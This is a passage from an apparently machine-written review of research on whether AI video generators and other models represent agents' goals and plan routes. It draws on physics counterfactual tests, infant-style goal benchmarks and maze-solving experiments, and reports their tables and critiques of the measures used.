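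The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3%, and the worst solved 5.7%. No model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. Scores fell below chance mainly because the models usually showed the same outcome twice, so one video had to be wrong. Among pairs that the judges could read clearly, this happened in 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of real ones. Six of the eleven models made the cube described above fall both times. This is close to what replaying the usual ending would produce.

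The scoring also lowers the results, because any unclear video or disagreement between the judges counts as wrong. In Luo and colleagues' breakdown, 307 attempts at realistic pairs across all the models got both outcomes right, and only 55 showed different outcomes but got them wrong, nearly always by swapping them. So when the models responded to the difference between two realistic pictures, they were right about 85% of the time. In simulated scenes the split was 60 to 42, which is not far from even. Luo and colleagues attribute the better results on realistic scenes to familiar visual cues, such as a cup visibly hanging over an edge.

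Two further tests used only simulated scenes. In one, the team moved an object in equal steps, only one of which should change the outcome. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the other steps as on the decisive one. By comparison, a vision-language model, which takes a picture and answers in text, changed its answer on 61% of decisive steps and 15% of the others. In the second test, the team moved the object through 30 positions, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. The three video models tested showed the unsafe outcome about equally often across the whole range, so they fail in clear cases as well as close ones.

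The pictures contained the necessary information, since a version of Gemini that wrote code to measure them solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs. The video models could also draw the correct outcome much more often when the prompt stated it, with the best score rising from 18.3% to 73.7%. The study compares the video models with chance and other AI systems but not with people, and it uses only one generated video per picture.

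### Running videos backwards

A model might predict an event well but render it badly. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using real clips instead of generated videos for the main test. They used violation of expectation, a method from infant research that compares surprise at an expected outcome with surprise at a matched unexpected one. They made a reversed copy of each of 1,232 clips, added the same noise to both versions and measured how well a model removed it, treating a larger denoising error as greater surprise. A model passes on a clip if its error is larger for the reversed version, so chance is 50%.

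The team tested 13 open models and asked people to pick out the reversed clips. They also used Gemini 3.0 Pro to separate clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, from clips without one, such as a car cruising. A model that registers causes should do better on the first group. The last column below gives the difference in percentage points.

| | All clips | Human action | Animals | Advantage on causal clips |
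|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 54.3% | 65.0% | −0.2 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2% | 66.2% | 36.5% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 66.9% | 38.0% | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 86.5% | 31.5% | −0.3 |
| Mochi 1 | 49.1% | 76.5% | 39.0% | 3.9 |

LTX-Video-2B was the best model overall at telling forwards from backwards, but it had no advantage on causal clips. Wan2.1-14B had the largest advantage, about two-thirds as large as the human one. That comparison overstates how close it is to people, because it passed only 54.8% of the causal clips, while people got 85.1% right.

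The human-action results are the most relevant to whether video models learn goals. HunyuanVideo and Mochi 1 both did better than people on these clips, though Mochi 1 only slightly. But HunyuanVideo passed on only 25.8% of the clips of general daily life, so its error was usually larger for the forward version than for the reversed one. A model insensitive to the direction of time would score about 50%. Xie and colleagues suggest that models scoring below chance capture local smoothness rather than the direction of time. Whatever causes HunyuanVideo's very low scores could also be contributing to its very high score on human actions.

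Even if a model could reliably tell reversed clips of human action from forward ones, this would be little evidence that it had learned goals. People normally walk forwards, so a model can detect a reversed walker from the movement of the legs. Reversing a clip also doesn't always remove the purpose from it. Putting down a cup becomes picking one up, and Heider and Simmel's viewers still saw purposes in a film played backwards.

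Xie and colleagues also found that larger models tended to rank higher, while Luo and colleagues found little benefit from size. Wan2.2-A14B came first in Xie and colleagues' combined ranking but solved only 14% of the Flip Test pairs. A model can evidently be sensitive to how events normally unfold but unable to work out which event is about to happen.

### Could a model fail at physics and still represent goals?

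None of these experiments tested for goal representations, and a model could have them and still fail every test. Predicting which of two cups a hand will reach for can be easier than predicting whether a box will fall, because the arm's direction can make the target obvious, while the fall may depend on a few centimetres of overhang. A cartoon character's goal can be clear even when the character runs off a cliff and hangs in the air. Similarly, a generator could represent the dog's goal and still draw its legs passing through the fence. It could even contain correct physical information that doesn't show in its videos and that only a probe of its internal activations would reveal.

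This reply removes an argument against goal representations but gives no evidence for them. It also works better for some parts of goal-directed behaviour than for others. To get a dog round a fence, a model needs to represent where the gap is and whether the dog fits through it. In the Flip Test, models often failed to distinguish a ball that fits through an opening from one that doesn't. A model with that weakness might represent a ball as the dog's target and still send the dog through a gap that is too small. The goal view would then be partly right about the model, but the dog's motion would not be goal-directed in the strict sense, because it would not adapt to obstacles.

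Video models depict events much better when the prompt states the ending. Similarly, they may be able to use a goal stated in the prompt without being able to infer one.

### When a store of cases becomes an abstraction

Copying cases is also hard to distinguish from learning rules when the cases are numerous and closely spaced, because both then produce the same videos over the range the cases cover. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, the training clips contained only very slow and very fast balls, and the model tended to shift medium speeds towards one extreme or the other. When the team narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. After training on clips where either a square or a ball moved, but never both, the model also correctly drew the two moving together.

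Kang and colleagues' work is open to interpretation. Motamed and colleagues cite it in support of the sceptics' claim about shortcuts, and later as a sign that video models can acquire physical laws with enough data.

Whether matching cases involves representing goals depends on which similarities the model uses. Suppose a generator continues a clip of a dog at a fence by drawing on clips of a cat at a hedge and a child at a wall. The clips have little colour or shape in common, but each shows a figure trying to reach something on the other side of a barrier. To match them on that basis, a network would need some internal information about what each figure was trying to reach. If that information affected the continuation, it would be a goal representation by the definition used here. If the network instead matched the dog to other brown animals on grass, it would be relying on a surface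 pattern. Kang and colleagues' ordering, in which colour comes first, suggests surface matching, at least for small models trained on simple shapes.

### How far the evidence transfers to people and animals

Evidence about how video generators handle physics makes pattern matching a serious explanation for how they depict agents, because the same networks generate both people and objects, and the training loss treats them the same way. If a model shows the same ending for a safe box and an unsafe one, researchers should check whether it also shows the same ending for a person who wants a cup and a person who doesn't.

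But the failure rate with boxes may not carry over to people. Footage of people is plentiful, while footage of boxes balanced at the edge of a desk is probably rare. Xie and colleagues cite the abundance of human activity online as a reason most of their models did well on clips of people. More footage could help a model learn about goals, but it also gives the model more cases to copy, so good performance with people is harder to interpret than good performance with boxes.

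A single picture is often enough to tell whether a box will fall, but a person's goal may become apparent only after they have moved for a while. The Flip Test gave every model only one frame, by design, which would be a poor basis for judging whether a model can infer goals from behaviour.

Physical tests like these also have one correct outcome, whereas a person at a fork could reasonably go either way. If a model shows the person going left in two different scenes, this may be chance rather than the model failing to respond to the difference between the scenes. Testing goals with counterfactual pairs therefore requires generating many videos of each scene from different seeds and comparing how often each ending occurs.

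## The view that reasoning about goals has to be built in

Some cognitive scientists argue that a system needs explicit machinery for goals, costs and plans to understand people, and that more training data is a poor substitute. They point out that infants have expectations about goals within their first year, after seeing far fewer examples than a neural network does. They have also written programs that reason explicitly about goals and beat neural networks on tests modelled on experiments with infants.

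### What infants expect

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand made the familiar reach to the left, now for the bear, than when it reached to the right for the ball. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) interprets this to mean that the infants expected the hand to go for the same object, not the same place. Infants showed no clear expectation of this kind when the moving thing was inanimate.

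György Gergely and colleagues (1995) tested 12-month-olds' expectations about routes. They showed the infants a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle, and then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. If the circle had jumped with nothing in its way from the start, infants had no clear expectation about what it would do next.

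Both experiments use violation of expectation, with looking time as the measure of surprise. The experimenter shows a series of similar events, then times how long the infant looks at each of two endings. The ending that should be surprising usually looks more like the earlier events, so an infant who simply prefers new sights would look longer at the other one.

For *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues tested infants over Zoom and asked the parents to close their eyes. The last frame of each video stayed on the screen for up to a minute, or until the infant had looked away for two seconds. The person timing the looks didn't know which ending was playing, and a second person who re-timed 48 sessions agreed almost perfectly with the first. The timing is therefore reliable, but an infant may look longer for reasons other than surprise.

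### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned these experiments into a test for machines called BIB. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. A model gets eight videos of an agent's behaviour and then a test video with either an expected or an unexpected ending. The model passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so random guessing would score 50%.

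The preference task is Woodward's experiment, and the efficiency task is based on Gergely's. In the multiple-agents task, a model should not assume that a new agent shares the first agent's preference. In the inaccessible-goal task, the model should expect the agent to go to its less preferred object only when walls enclose the preferred one. In the instrumental task, it should expect the agent to fetch a key only if a removable barrier stands between the agent and the object.

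Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next action. The third predicted the next frame and learned from its pixel errors, which makes it similar to today's video generators, though smaller. They trained the networks on 80% of a set of 28,000 episodes in which the elements of the test appeared separately. For example, an agent chose consistently between two objects right next to it, or crossed the grid to reach a single object, but never did both in the same episode.

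The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network got right and the scores of an explicit model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

| Task | Action network, simple | Action network, recurrent | Next-frame network | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
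| Multiple agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency, overall | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| Efficiency, compared with an agent that made needless detours | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action, overall | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |
| Instrumental action, barrier sometimes in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The next-frame network scored 99.2% and 99.9% on the two parts of the efficiency task that test whether it can tell a direct path from an indirect one, but it was at chance on which object the agent preferred. In about 70% of trials, the two recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, one of the simpler explanations for purposeful motion discussed in the previous section. The simple action network did worse than chance because it predicted that the agent would return to the same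 place. A network can evidently find a good route around a wall without keeping track of the agent's goal, so a sensible route in a generated video is weak evidence that the model represents a goal.

### Eleven-month-olds on the same test

Stojnic and colleagues then gave BIB's tasks to 58 infants aged about 11 months, splitting the efficiency task in two to make six tasks in total. They collected 288 responses, and 32 infants completed all six.

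The infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks, the preference task, where the result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the task with an efficient agent (p = 0.008). Infants who saw the efficient agent before the inefficient one looked at the needless detour for an average of 11.5 seconds and at the direct path for 7.9 seconds. The infants showed no significant difference in the other four tasks, though in the multiple-agents task they tended to look longer at the newcomer, perhaps just because it was new.

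The three networks, retrained for this study, matched the infants' results for the efficient agent but showed the opposite pattern for preference. Their errors were larger when the agent went to the same object in a new place than when it went to a different object in the old place.

Stojnic and colleagues conclude that infants have a comprehensive understanding of agents as rational and goal-directed. Two tasks out of six only weakly support "comprehensive", although both results agree with earlier experiments and a pilot study. The infants may also have needed more time with the more complicated displays. In the instrumental task, the 21 infants whose attention had fallen by half during the earlier videos did look longer when the agent fetched a key it didn't need. The other 27 tended to do the reverse. Stojnic and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

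The explicit model scores 98.5% on BIB's instrumental-action tasks, where infants as a group showed no effect. A high BIB score therefore shows that a model agrees with the principles researchers attribute to infants, but not necessarily with how infants respond.

### From candidate goals to a posterior

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model performs inverse planning explicitly. It represents each agent by two unknowns, the agent's preferences among objects and its efficiency, and updates both after every video.

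It first lists the objects the agent could be heading for and removes any the agent cannot reach. Each object starts with a count of one, which rises by one whenever the agent clearly chooses that object. If there are two objects and the agent has visited one eight times and never the other, the probability that it will choose the same object again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%.

For each candidate goal, a search algorithm then finds the cheapest route from every square the agent visits and from the neighbouring squares. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2. The model turns these costs into predictions about the next move:

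P(move) ∝ exp(−β · cost of reaching the goal by way of that move)

β is the agent's efficiency. If one move leads to a route that takes 5 steps and another to a route that takes 7, an agent with β = 0.8 prefers the shorter route by about 5 to 1, and an agent with β = 0.2 by only about 1.5 to 1. β is the penalty for wasted steps from the two-target example, but the model now estimates its size from the agent's record.

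Bayes' rule combines these predictions with the starting probabilities to give the posterior, which is the updated probability of each goal and efficiency.

The model measures surprise partly by how far its posterior over the agent's goal moves. If the agent goes to its usual object, the probability of that goal rises from 90% to nearly 100%, a shift of about 10 points. If it goes to the other object, the shift is about 90 points. The model makes a similar calculation for efficiency, and a third measure captures moves that no goal explains well. The model converts each of the three measures into a plausibility rating and multiplies the ratings, so one low rating makes the whole video implausible.

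This method solves most of BIB, but the comparison with the neural networks is uneven. The next-frame network worked from pixels, while the explicit model read the positions and identities of everything from data files. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version working from 3D observations performed similarly on a related dataset, but give no scores. They also tuned the explicit model's plausibility ratings on 220 synthetic episodes that included implausible behaviour, which BIB's training set leaves out. Several of the model's parts also correspond closely to BIB's tasks. One handles preferences and another efficiency, a rule deletes unreachable objects, and the description of the grid includes keys and locks. The near-perfect scores therefore show that these principles are sufficient for the test when someone supplies them, but not that a network couldn't learn them.

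### AGENT and its four scenarios

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) makes a fairer comparison because it gives both the neural network and the explicit model the true state of the scene. It contains 8,400 animations of simple 3D shapes that walk, climb and jump. Two of its scenarios extend Woodward's and Gergely's experiments by adding ramps, gaps, doors and bridges.

The unobserved constraints scenario reverses the usual inference by having the viewer infer a hidden obstacle from the agent's action. The agent jumps while a screen hides the middle of its path, and the screen then falls. The viewer should expect to see a wall there rather than empty floor, because a wall would explain the jump. In the cost–reward scenario, the agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but only an easy one to reach another. When both objects are later equally easy to reach, the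 agent should choose the one it worked harder for.

Shu and colleagues' network, ToMnet-G, condenses the earlier videos into a summary of the agent and uses it to predict the agent's path. Their explicit model, BIPaCK, rebuilds the scene in a physics engine and tries different rewards for the objects and penalties for the movements. A planner computes a path for each combination. The model gives more weight to combinations whose paths resemble the agent's earlier behaviour, and it measures surprise as the average distance between the weighted predictions and the path in the test video.

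| Scenario | People | ToMnet-G | ToMnet-G, scenario left out of training | BIPaCK | BIPaCK, scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 95% | 84% | 71% | 99% | 98% |
| Action efficiency | 91% | 98% | 65% | 97% | 95% |
| Unobserved constraints | 92% | 89% | 73% | 90% | 87% |
| Cost–reward trade-offs | 87% | 89% | 75% | 95% | 92% |
| All | 91% | 90% | 71% | 96% | 94% |

ToMnet-G does about as well as a single person on scenarios like those it trained on, but partly by using shortcuts. In two of the four kinds of goal-preference trial, the object behind the harder obstacle is never the right one. ToMnet-G got 100% on those and only 57% and 67% on the others. When Shu and colleagues left one kind of efficiency trial out of training, in which the agent's surprising action is to walk through a solid wall, the network got just 5% right. It nearly always rated walking through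 the wall as less surprising than going around or over it.

BIPaCK's results barely change when a scenario is missing from training, which is the best evidence here for building in reasoning about goals. But BIPaCK has a physics engine as well as a planner, and the network has neither. Treating a wall as passable is an error about physics, whatever the network represents about goals. Shu and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning about goals from the benefit of knowing what bodies can do.

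### Two agents in a world with physics

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at that question more directly in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, using PHASE, a dataset of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two trapezoidal agents of different sizes and strengths move among walls and push circles towards coloured landmarks. Each agent has one of 36 possible goals, which include stopping the other from reaching its goal. In 100 test videos, people correctly identified an individual agent's goal 78% of the time, and whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89% of the time.

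The explicit model, SIMPLE, starts with 15 guesses about a video. Each guess specifies both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. A planner and a physics engine then simulate each guess, which scores higher the closer its simulation is to the real trajectories. SIMPLE picks a short stretch of the video, usually one where a simulation fits badly, uses it to propose a revised guess, and accepts or rejects the revision according to how well it fits. After six rounds, it calculates the probability of each goal by adding up the weights of the guesses that share it.

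Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with SocialGNN (a neural network trained on PHASE), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a planner with no physics. SIMPLE was the most accurate. Its probabilities for goals correlated at 0.82 with the distribution of people's answers, while the alternatives stayed below 0.6. The difference was greatest when the agents pulled the same circle towards different landmarks. SIMPLE identified the agents' relationship correctly in 91% of these scenes. SocialGNN never did, and often mistook the conflict for cooperation. SIMPLE was less accurate on the agents' exact goals in these scenes, identifying 59% correctly, compared with 76% for people.

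The planner without physics scored only 35% on goals, even when the agents ignored each other, so SIMPLE's advantage depends on representing physics as well as goals. It also depends on a close match between the model and the test. SIMPLE's simulator generates animations with the same kinds of agents, goals and relationships as PHASE, by a process very like the one that produced the test videos, and nobody has such a simulator for ordinary footage of people.

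### Does it have to be built in?

The neural networks tested on BIB and AGENT date from 2021 and learned from small, artificial datasets. Larger models with general training now do much better on at least one of the infant tasks. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) gave a version of Woodward's experiment to 200 adults and eight vision-language models. In half of the videos, a person or animal went to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed a ball or similar item towards one of them. The two objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose between two pictures of what would happen next. The right answer was that the person or animal would go to the same object as before, while the pushed item would go to the same side as before.

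| | Living actor | Pushed object |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% |

Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults on both, apparently without being given a planner or a list of candidate goals. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly chose the same side whatever was moving, so general training doesn't reliably produce the distinction. These models also learned from huge amounts of text, which may well include descriptions of Woodward's experiment. Their results are therefore better evidence that built-in machinery is unnecessary than that video alone is enough.

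Treger and Ullman favour an intermediate position, in which a network learns simple concepts first and uses them to learn harder ones. They trained two networks to predict where an actor would go, and gave one of them a label for whether the actor was alive. With 320 examples, the network with the label reached 100% accuracy and the other about 80%. In another experiment, a network learned to work out the label from whether the actor had moved on its own. The label almost determines the answer in this task, so the size of the advantage is unsurprising, but the experiments do show that a concept can help without being there from the start.

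Knowing an agent's destination helps with longer predictions too. In *Animate Agent World Modeling Benchmark*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the coordinates of simulated robots that pick up objects and always deliver them to the same spot. Starting from the pick-up, no ordinary network predicted the delivery correctly more than half the time. Many predicted that the robot would keep moving in the same direction or stand still. A network that was also given the true final state did far better, but it did not have to work out the goal itself, and the best of the other networks had no component for predicting goals.

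"Built in" also covers two claims, that some representation of goals, costs and physical limits helps a model with unfamiliar situations, and that engineers have to put it there. The experiments support the first much more strongly than the second. Shu and colleagues conclude that a model must "acquire or have built-in representations of how agents plan", which leaves room for learning them. Ying and colleagues go further and suggest training a network to reproduce SIMPLE's conclusions without running the simulations, partly because people understand such scenes too quickly to be simulating everything.

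The most direct test would be to run a large video generator on BIB or AGENT. A limited search found no such result for any generator from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how researchers already score video models' surprise in physics tests. Li and colleagues tested generators on people's perceptions, beliefs and wants, and conclude that future systems need to model mental states. However, their results don't show whether more training could achieve this.

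A generator might also fail BIB or AGENT because it couldn't take in the agent's history, even if it could represent a goal apparent within a single clip. BIB requires a model to remember eight earlier videos of the same agent, and even the shortest AGENT animation has almost 200 frames, while Wan typically generates 81 frames at a time.

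## When a video model solves a maze, does it plan?

A maze is a convenient test of planning because a program can check the answer and only one figure in the picture should move. But a model can get the figure to the goal without planning, for instance by moving it through a wall or by happening to choose the right turns. The model has planned the route only if the route depends on where the goal and walls are, and some part of the model's computation rules out routes that fail.

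The prompts in these experiments also specify what the figure should reach. The experiments therefore test whether a model can use a stated goal, which corresponds to the factor p(future | g, past) in the sum over goals. They don't show whether it can infer a goal from behaviour.

### Veo 3 and the "chain of frames"

In September 2025, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind claimed in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that the company's Veo 3 showed early forms of visual reasoning, including solving mazes. They gave the model pictures of mazes and told it to slide a red circle along the white corridors to a green circle. They used 50 random mazes of each size and generated ten eight-second videos per maze. A program then checked each video frame by frame and marked it as a failure if the red circle crossed a wall or the green circle moved.

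Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten tries, while Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, solved 14%. A maze counted as solved if at least one of the ten videos was correct. If every try had the same chance of success, a 14% chance per try would be enough to produce Veo 3's result, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. Some mazes are easier than others, so the real average per try was probably higher than 14%, but a single video still succeeds much less than 78% of the time. In a separate demonstration in which a mouse had to find cheese, Veo 3 succeeded in 2 of 12 videos.

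Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a method known as chain of thought. Wiedemer and colleagues proposed that successive frames could play the same role for a video model, and called this a "chain of frames". They based the proposal on finished videos and did not examine how Veo 3 computes them. Their own results on rectangular mazes count against the proposal, because Google's image editor, Nano Banana, did as well as Veo 3 or better while drawing the whole path in a single edit, without intermediate frames. Nano Banana failed completely on irregular, hand-drawn mazes, so frames may still help with those.

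Google's interface uses a language model to rewrite prompts, so the solution might also have come from that model. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably explains Veo's success on a simple Sudoku. It is less likely for mazes, since they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve them from the picture alone.

### What counts as solving a maze

Success rates from different studies can measure very different things. Two months later, *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VR-Bench, a set of 7,920 maze videos. (The lead author, Wan, shares a name with Alibaba's Wan models.) The table gives three of VR-Bench's measures for regular mazes, which have corridors on a grid.

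| Model | Path ends at the goal | Path is exactly the shortest route | Maze Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75.0% | 1.4% | 96.5 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 75.0% | 0.0% | 87.7 |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 0.0% | 80.5 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 85.5 |
| Wan2.2-5B, fine-tuned on mazes | 76.4% | 33.3% | 91.2 |

The first column is what VR-Bench calls the success rate. It depends only on where the path ends, so a ball that goes through three walls on its way to the goal counts as a success. The second column counts a single step off the shortest route as a failure, even if the ball never touches a wall. Sora 2's rate of legal solutions could therefore be anywhere between 1.4% and 75%.

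Maze Fidelity measures how much of the background stays the same as in the first frame, not the success rate, so a video in which nothing moved would score 100. The original Wan2.2-5B scored 85.5 while hardly ever getting the ball to the goal.

The fine-tuned model learned from videos of the shortest routes, found by a solver program. Wan and colleagues interpret its improvement as reasoning that fine-tuning brought out. They also tested how the improvement carried over from one type of maze to another. One type, the trapfield, is an open floor with traps instead of walls. A model fine-tuned only on trapfields got the ball to the goal in 93.1% of regular mazes, more than the model fine-tuned on regular mazes did. But it never took the shortest route, and on average it followed only the first 11% of that route. The ball may have gone through walls or wandered, but either way, the model had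 learned to end the video with the ball at the goal and not how to find the way there.

Changing the maze's textures could also sharply lower a trained model's success rate. The trapfield model succeeded in every trapfield with the textures it had trained on, but in only 38.9% with a second set of textures and 1.4% with a third. However, a model fine-tuned on 3D mazes stayed above 97% when the textures changed.

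### A route by the fifth step

Newman and colleagues studied how the route forms during denoising. They used over 480 mazes, some from VR-Bench but most from Frozen Lake, a simple game in which an elf starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a gift without stepping on a frozen lake. The Frozen Lake grids ranged from 4×4 to 10×10 cells, and lakes covered 20% to 80% of each grid. The team ran Wan2.2-14B with 40 denoising steps and a faster version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 with 8.

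At several points in the process, they decoded the clean-sample estimate and measured how much movement it showed in each cell, added up over all the frames. This gives a map of where the elf goes, though not in what order. They then compared the map a from an early step with the map b from the finished video:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a|·|b|)

The similarity is 1 if the maps have the same distribution of movement over the cells and 0 if they have no cells in common. On 163 mazes of size 4×4, Wan's average similarity was 0.93 at step 5 and close to 1 by step 10. Newman and colleagues call this early plan commitment.

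The 93% is the average similarity between the early estimates and the finished routes, not the share of routes that were final by step 5. Suppose that a finished route covers six cells, not counting the gift's cell, which the measure leaves out, and that the early estimate is an even mixture of this route and another that shares four of the six cells. If movement on the unshared cells counts half as much, the similarity is 5/√30, or 0.91. An estimate that was still undecided between two similar routes could therefore score almost as high as the reported average. An even mixture of two routes that share only the starting cell would score 0.76, so the average does show that most estimates were no longer split between very different routes.

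Newman and colleagues also took the model's estimate from an early step, added noise to it again and let the model finish the video. The new routes differed from one another by at most 25%, compared with 68% for routes from different seeds. They describe the measure in two different ways, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The initial noise therefore largely determines the route. This counts slightly against calling the process planning, because a system that worked out the way through a maze with only one or two good routes should arrive at much the same route from any seed.

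### How much the screening program contributes

If the route is visible by step 5, there is no need to finish a video whose route is already bad. Newman and colleagues therefore partly denoised many seeds, scored the early estimates with a separate program, and finished only the two best. The program knows where the gift and all the lakes are. It uses this formula:

score = 1 − (final distance to the gift / starting distance) − 0.5 × (share of frames on a lake)

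A seed scores 1 if its elf reaches the gift without touching a lake. If the elf takes a shortcut and spends a fifth of the video on a lake, the seed scores 0.9. The program will therefore choose a legal route over the shortcut if any of the candidates takes one.

Success also depended heavily on the length of the route. Wan usually completed routes of up to nine moves, but even with screening, it succeeded less than 10% of the time on routes of 13 moves or more. Newman and colleagues suspect that the clips are too short. Wan's 81 frames leave about six per move on a 13-move route, so Wan may be limited by how fast the elf walks rather than by a lack of planning ability.

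To get round this limit, they linked several videos together. The program found the elf's last position on safe ground, checked that it was closer to the gift than before, and used that frame to start the next video. They allowed up to three rounds, with screening in each. On mazes that needed 10 to 13 moves, this raised the success rate from 7.3% to 67.3%, compared with 16.4% for screening alone.

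Most of these success rates include the program's help. The table shows the share of Frozen Lake mazes that Wan solved with different amounts of help.

| Grid | Seeds picked at random | Ten finished videos, best two by score | Early screening | Screening and linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.7% | 86.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 6×6 | 14.9% | 43.6% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| 8×8 | 3.9% | 22.1% | 33.8% | 46.8% |
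| 10×10 | 1.8% | 9.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Only the first column shows the model's performance without the program's help. Newman and colleagues describe the method in the second column as the same procedure with scoring at the last step, so the 7.3% baseline for long mazes appears to include that help. The last column also uses up to three times as much computation as the two before it.

A procedure that generates possible moves, checks them against a map and continues from the best one is a search. The 67.3% measures the model and the program together. It is good evidence that Wan often produces a usable stretch of route, but it doesn't show that Wan can distinguish usable stretches from unusable ones, since the program checked them.

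### Do the lakes matter?

Newman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of lakes in a maze and the model's success (−0.05 to 0.05). On the two largest grids, success fell as routes got longer, with a correlation of about −0.8. They conclude that avoiding obstacles is not what limits the model.

A calculation for an elf that ignores lakes shows why this might seem impressive. On a 4×4 grid, the shortest way from corner to corner takes six moves and passes through five cells in between. If each of these is safe with probability 0.6, the whole route is safe with probability

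0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

A blind elf would survive 32.8% of the time with lakes on 20% of the cells, and 0.03% of the time with lakes on 80%. Its success should therefore fall about a thousandfold over the range of densities that Newman and colleagues used. If success doesn't fall at all, the model is apparently taking the lakes into account.

But this calculation places the lakes at random, whereas a maze must have a solution. There are 20 shortest routes between opposite corners of a 4×4 grid. If only one is safe, an elf that chooses a route at random from these 20 succeeds 5% of the time, however many lakes there are.

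The correlations also come from results after screening, which can hide how often individual candidates fail. With Newman and colleagues' full budget for a 4×4 maze, the program could choose among 66 candidates. If each had only a 5% chance of being safe, at least one would be safe with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or about 97%. The program could therefore get nearly perfect results from an elf that ignored the lakes. Wan's elf doesn't necessarily ignore them. Random seeds succeeded in 40.7% of 4×4 mazes, far more than 5%, although many of those mazes had the gift closer than the far corner, which would also make them easier for an elf that ignored the lakes.

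Density may be a poor measure of difficulty in any case. When lakes cover most of the grid, a wrong step is more likely to be fatal, but the remaining ground also forms a visible trail, and following a trail is easier than choosing a way across open ground. The two effects could cancel out. Newman and colleagues built some special mazes that separate them better, and they reported how often individual seeds succeeded without any help from the program:

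| Maze | Shortest safe route | Seeds that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gift one or two moves away | 1–2 moves | 60% |
| Over 75% lakes, with a single corridor | 3–7 moves | 69% |
| Gift very close, with a lake in between | 4–5 moves | 6% |
| 4×4 grid, wall of lakes in front of the gift | 8 moves | 29% |
| 6×6 grid, wall of lakes in front of the gift | 12 moves | 0% |

The elf did well when the safe ground formed a corridor. When a single lake lay between it and a nearby gift, it nearly always failed, even though the route around the lake was well within the length Wan usually manages. In 55% of those failures, the elf went straight across the lake. These results are what we would expect if the model moved the figure towards a conspicuous target and followed visible paths where they existed. There were only a few mazes of each kind, so the exact percentages matter less than the tenfold difference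 between mazes with a clear path to a nearby gift and mazes where a lake blocked the way.

Wan's elf sometimes shows goal-directed motion in the strict sense, but in the simplest case that requires a detour, 94% of the seeds failed.

On the 4×4 grids with a wall of lakes, the most common failure, at 80%, was that the gift slid towards the elf. In other hard mazes, a second elf appeared next to the gift. Newman and colleagues say that the model keeps the "intent" of the task but breaks its rules. A simpler explanation is that their prompt included the instruction to "end with the elf touching the gift". Wan denoises the last frames together with the first, so the prompt can shape the ending directly, even if no legal moves lead to it. The stated goal would then control how the video ends more than how the elf moves, which would be a form of optimism bias.

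### Several routes at once

In another study from March 2026, *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues found evidence of something closer to a search. They also decoded clean-sample estimates, and saw several possible solutions in the early ones. In a maze, faint traces ran along several paths at once, and all but one faded as denoising continued. A robot took both an upper and a lower route, and a plant moved towards four different shelves. The team checked 200 examples by eye and found overlapping solutions of this kind in 72%.

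They conclude that the model reasons from one denoising step to the next, and propose the term "chain of steps" in place of Wiedemer and colleagues' "chain of frames". They compare this to breadth-first search, a method that explores all branches of a problem in parallel, and say that the model evaluates candidate solutions and discards the bad ones.

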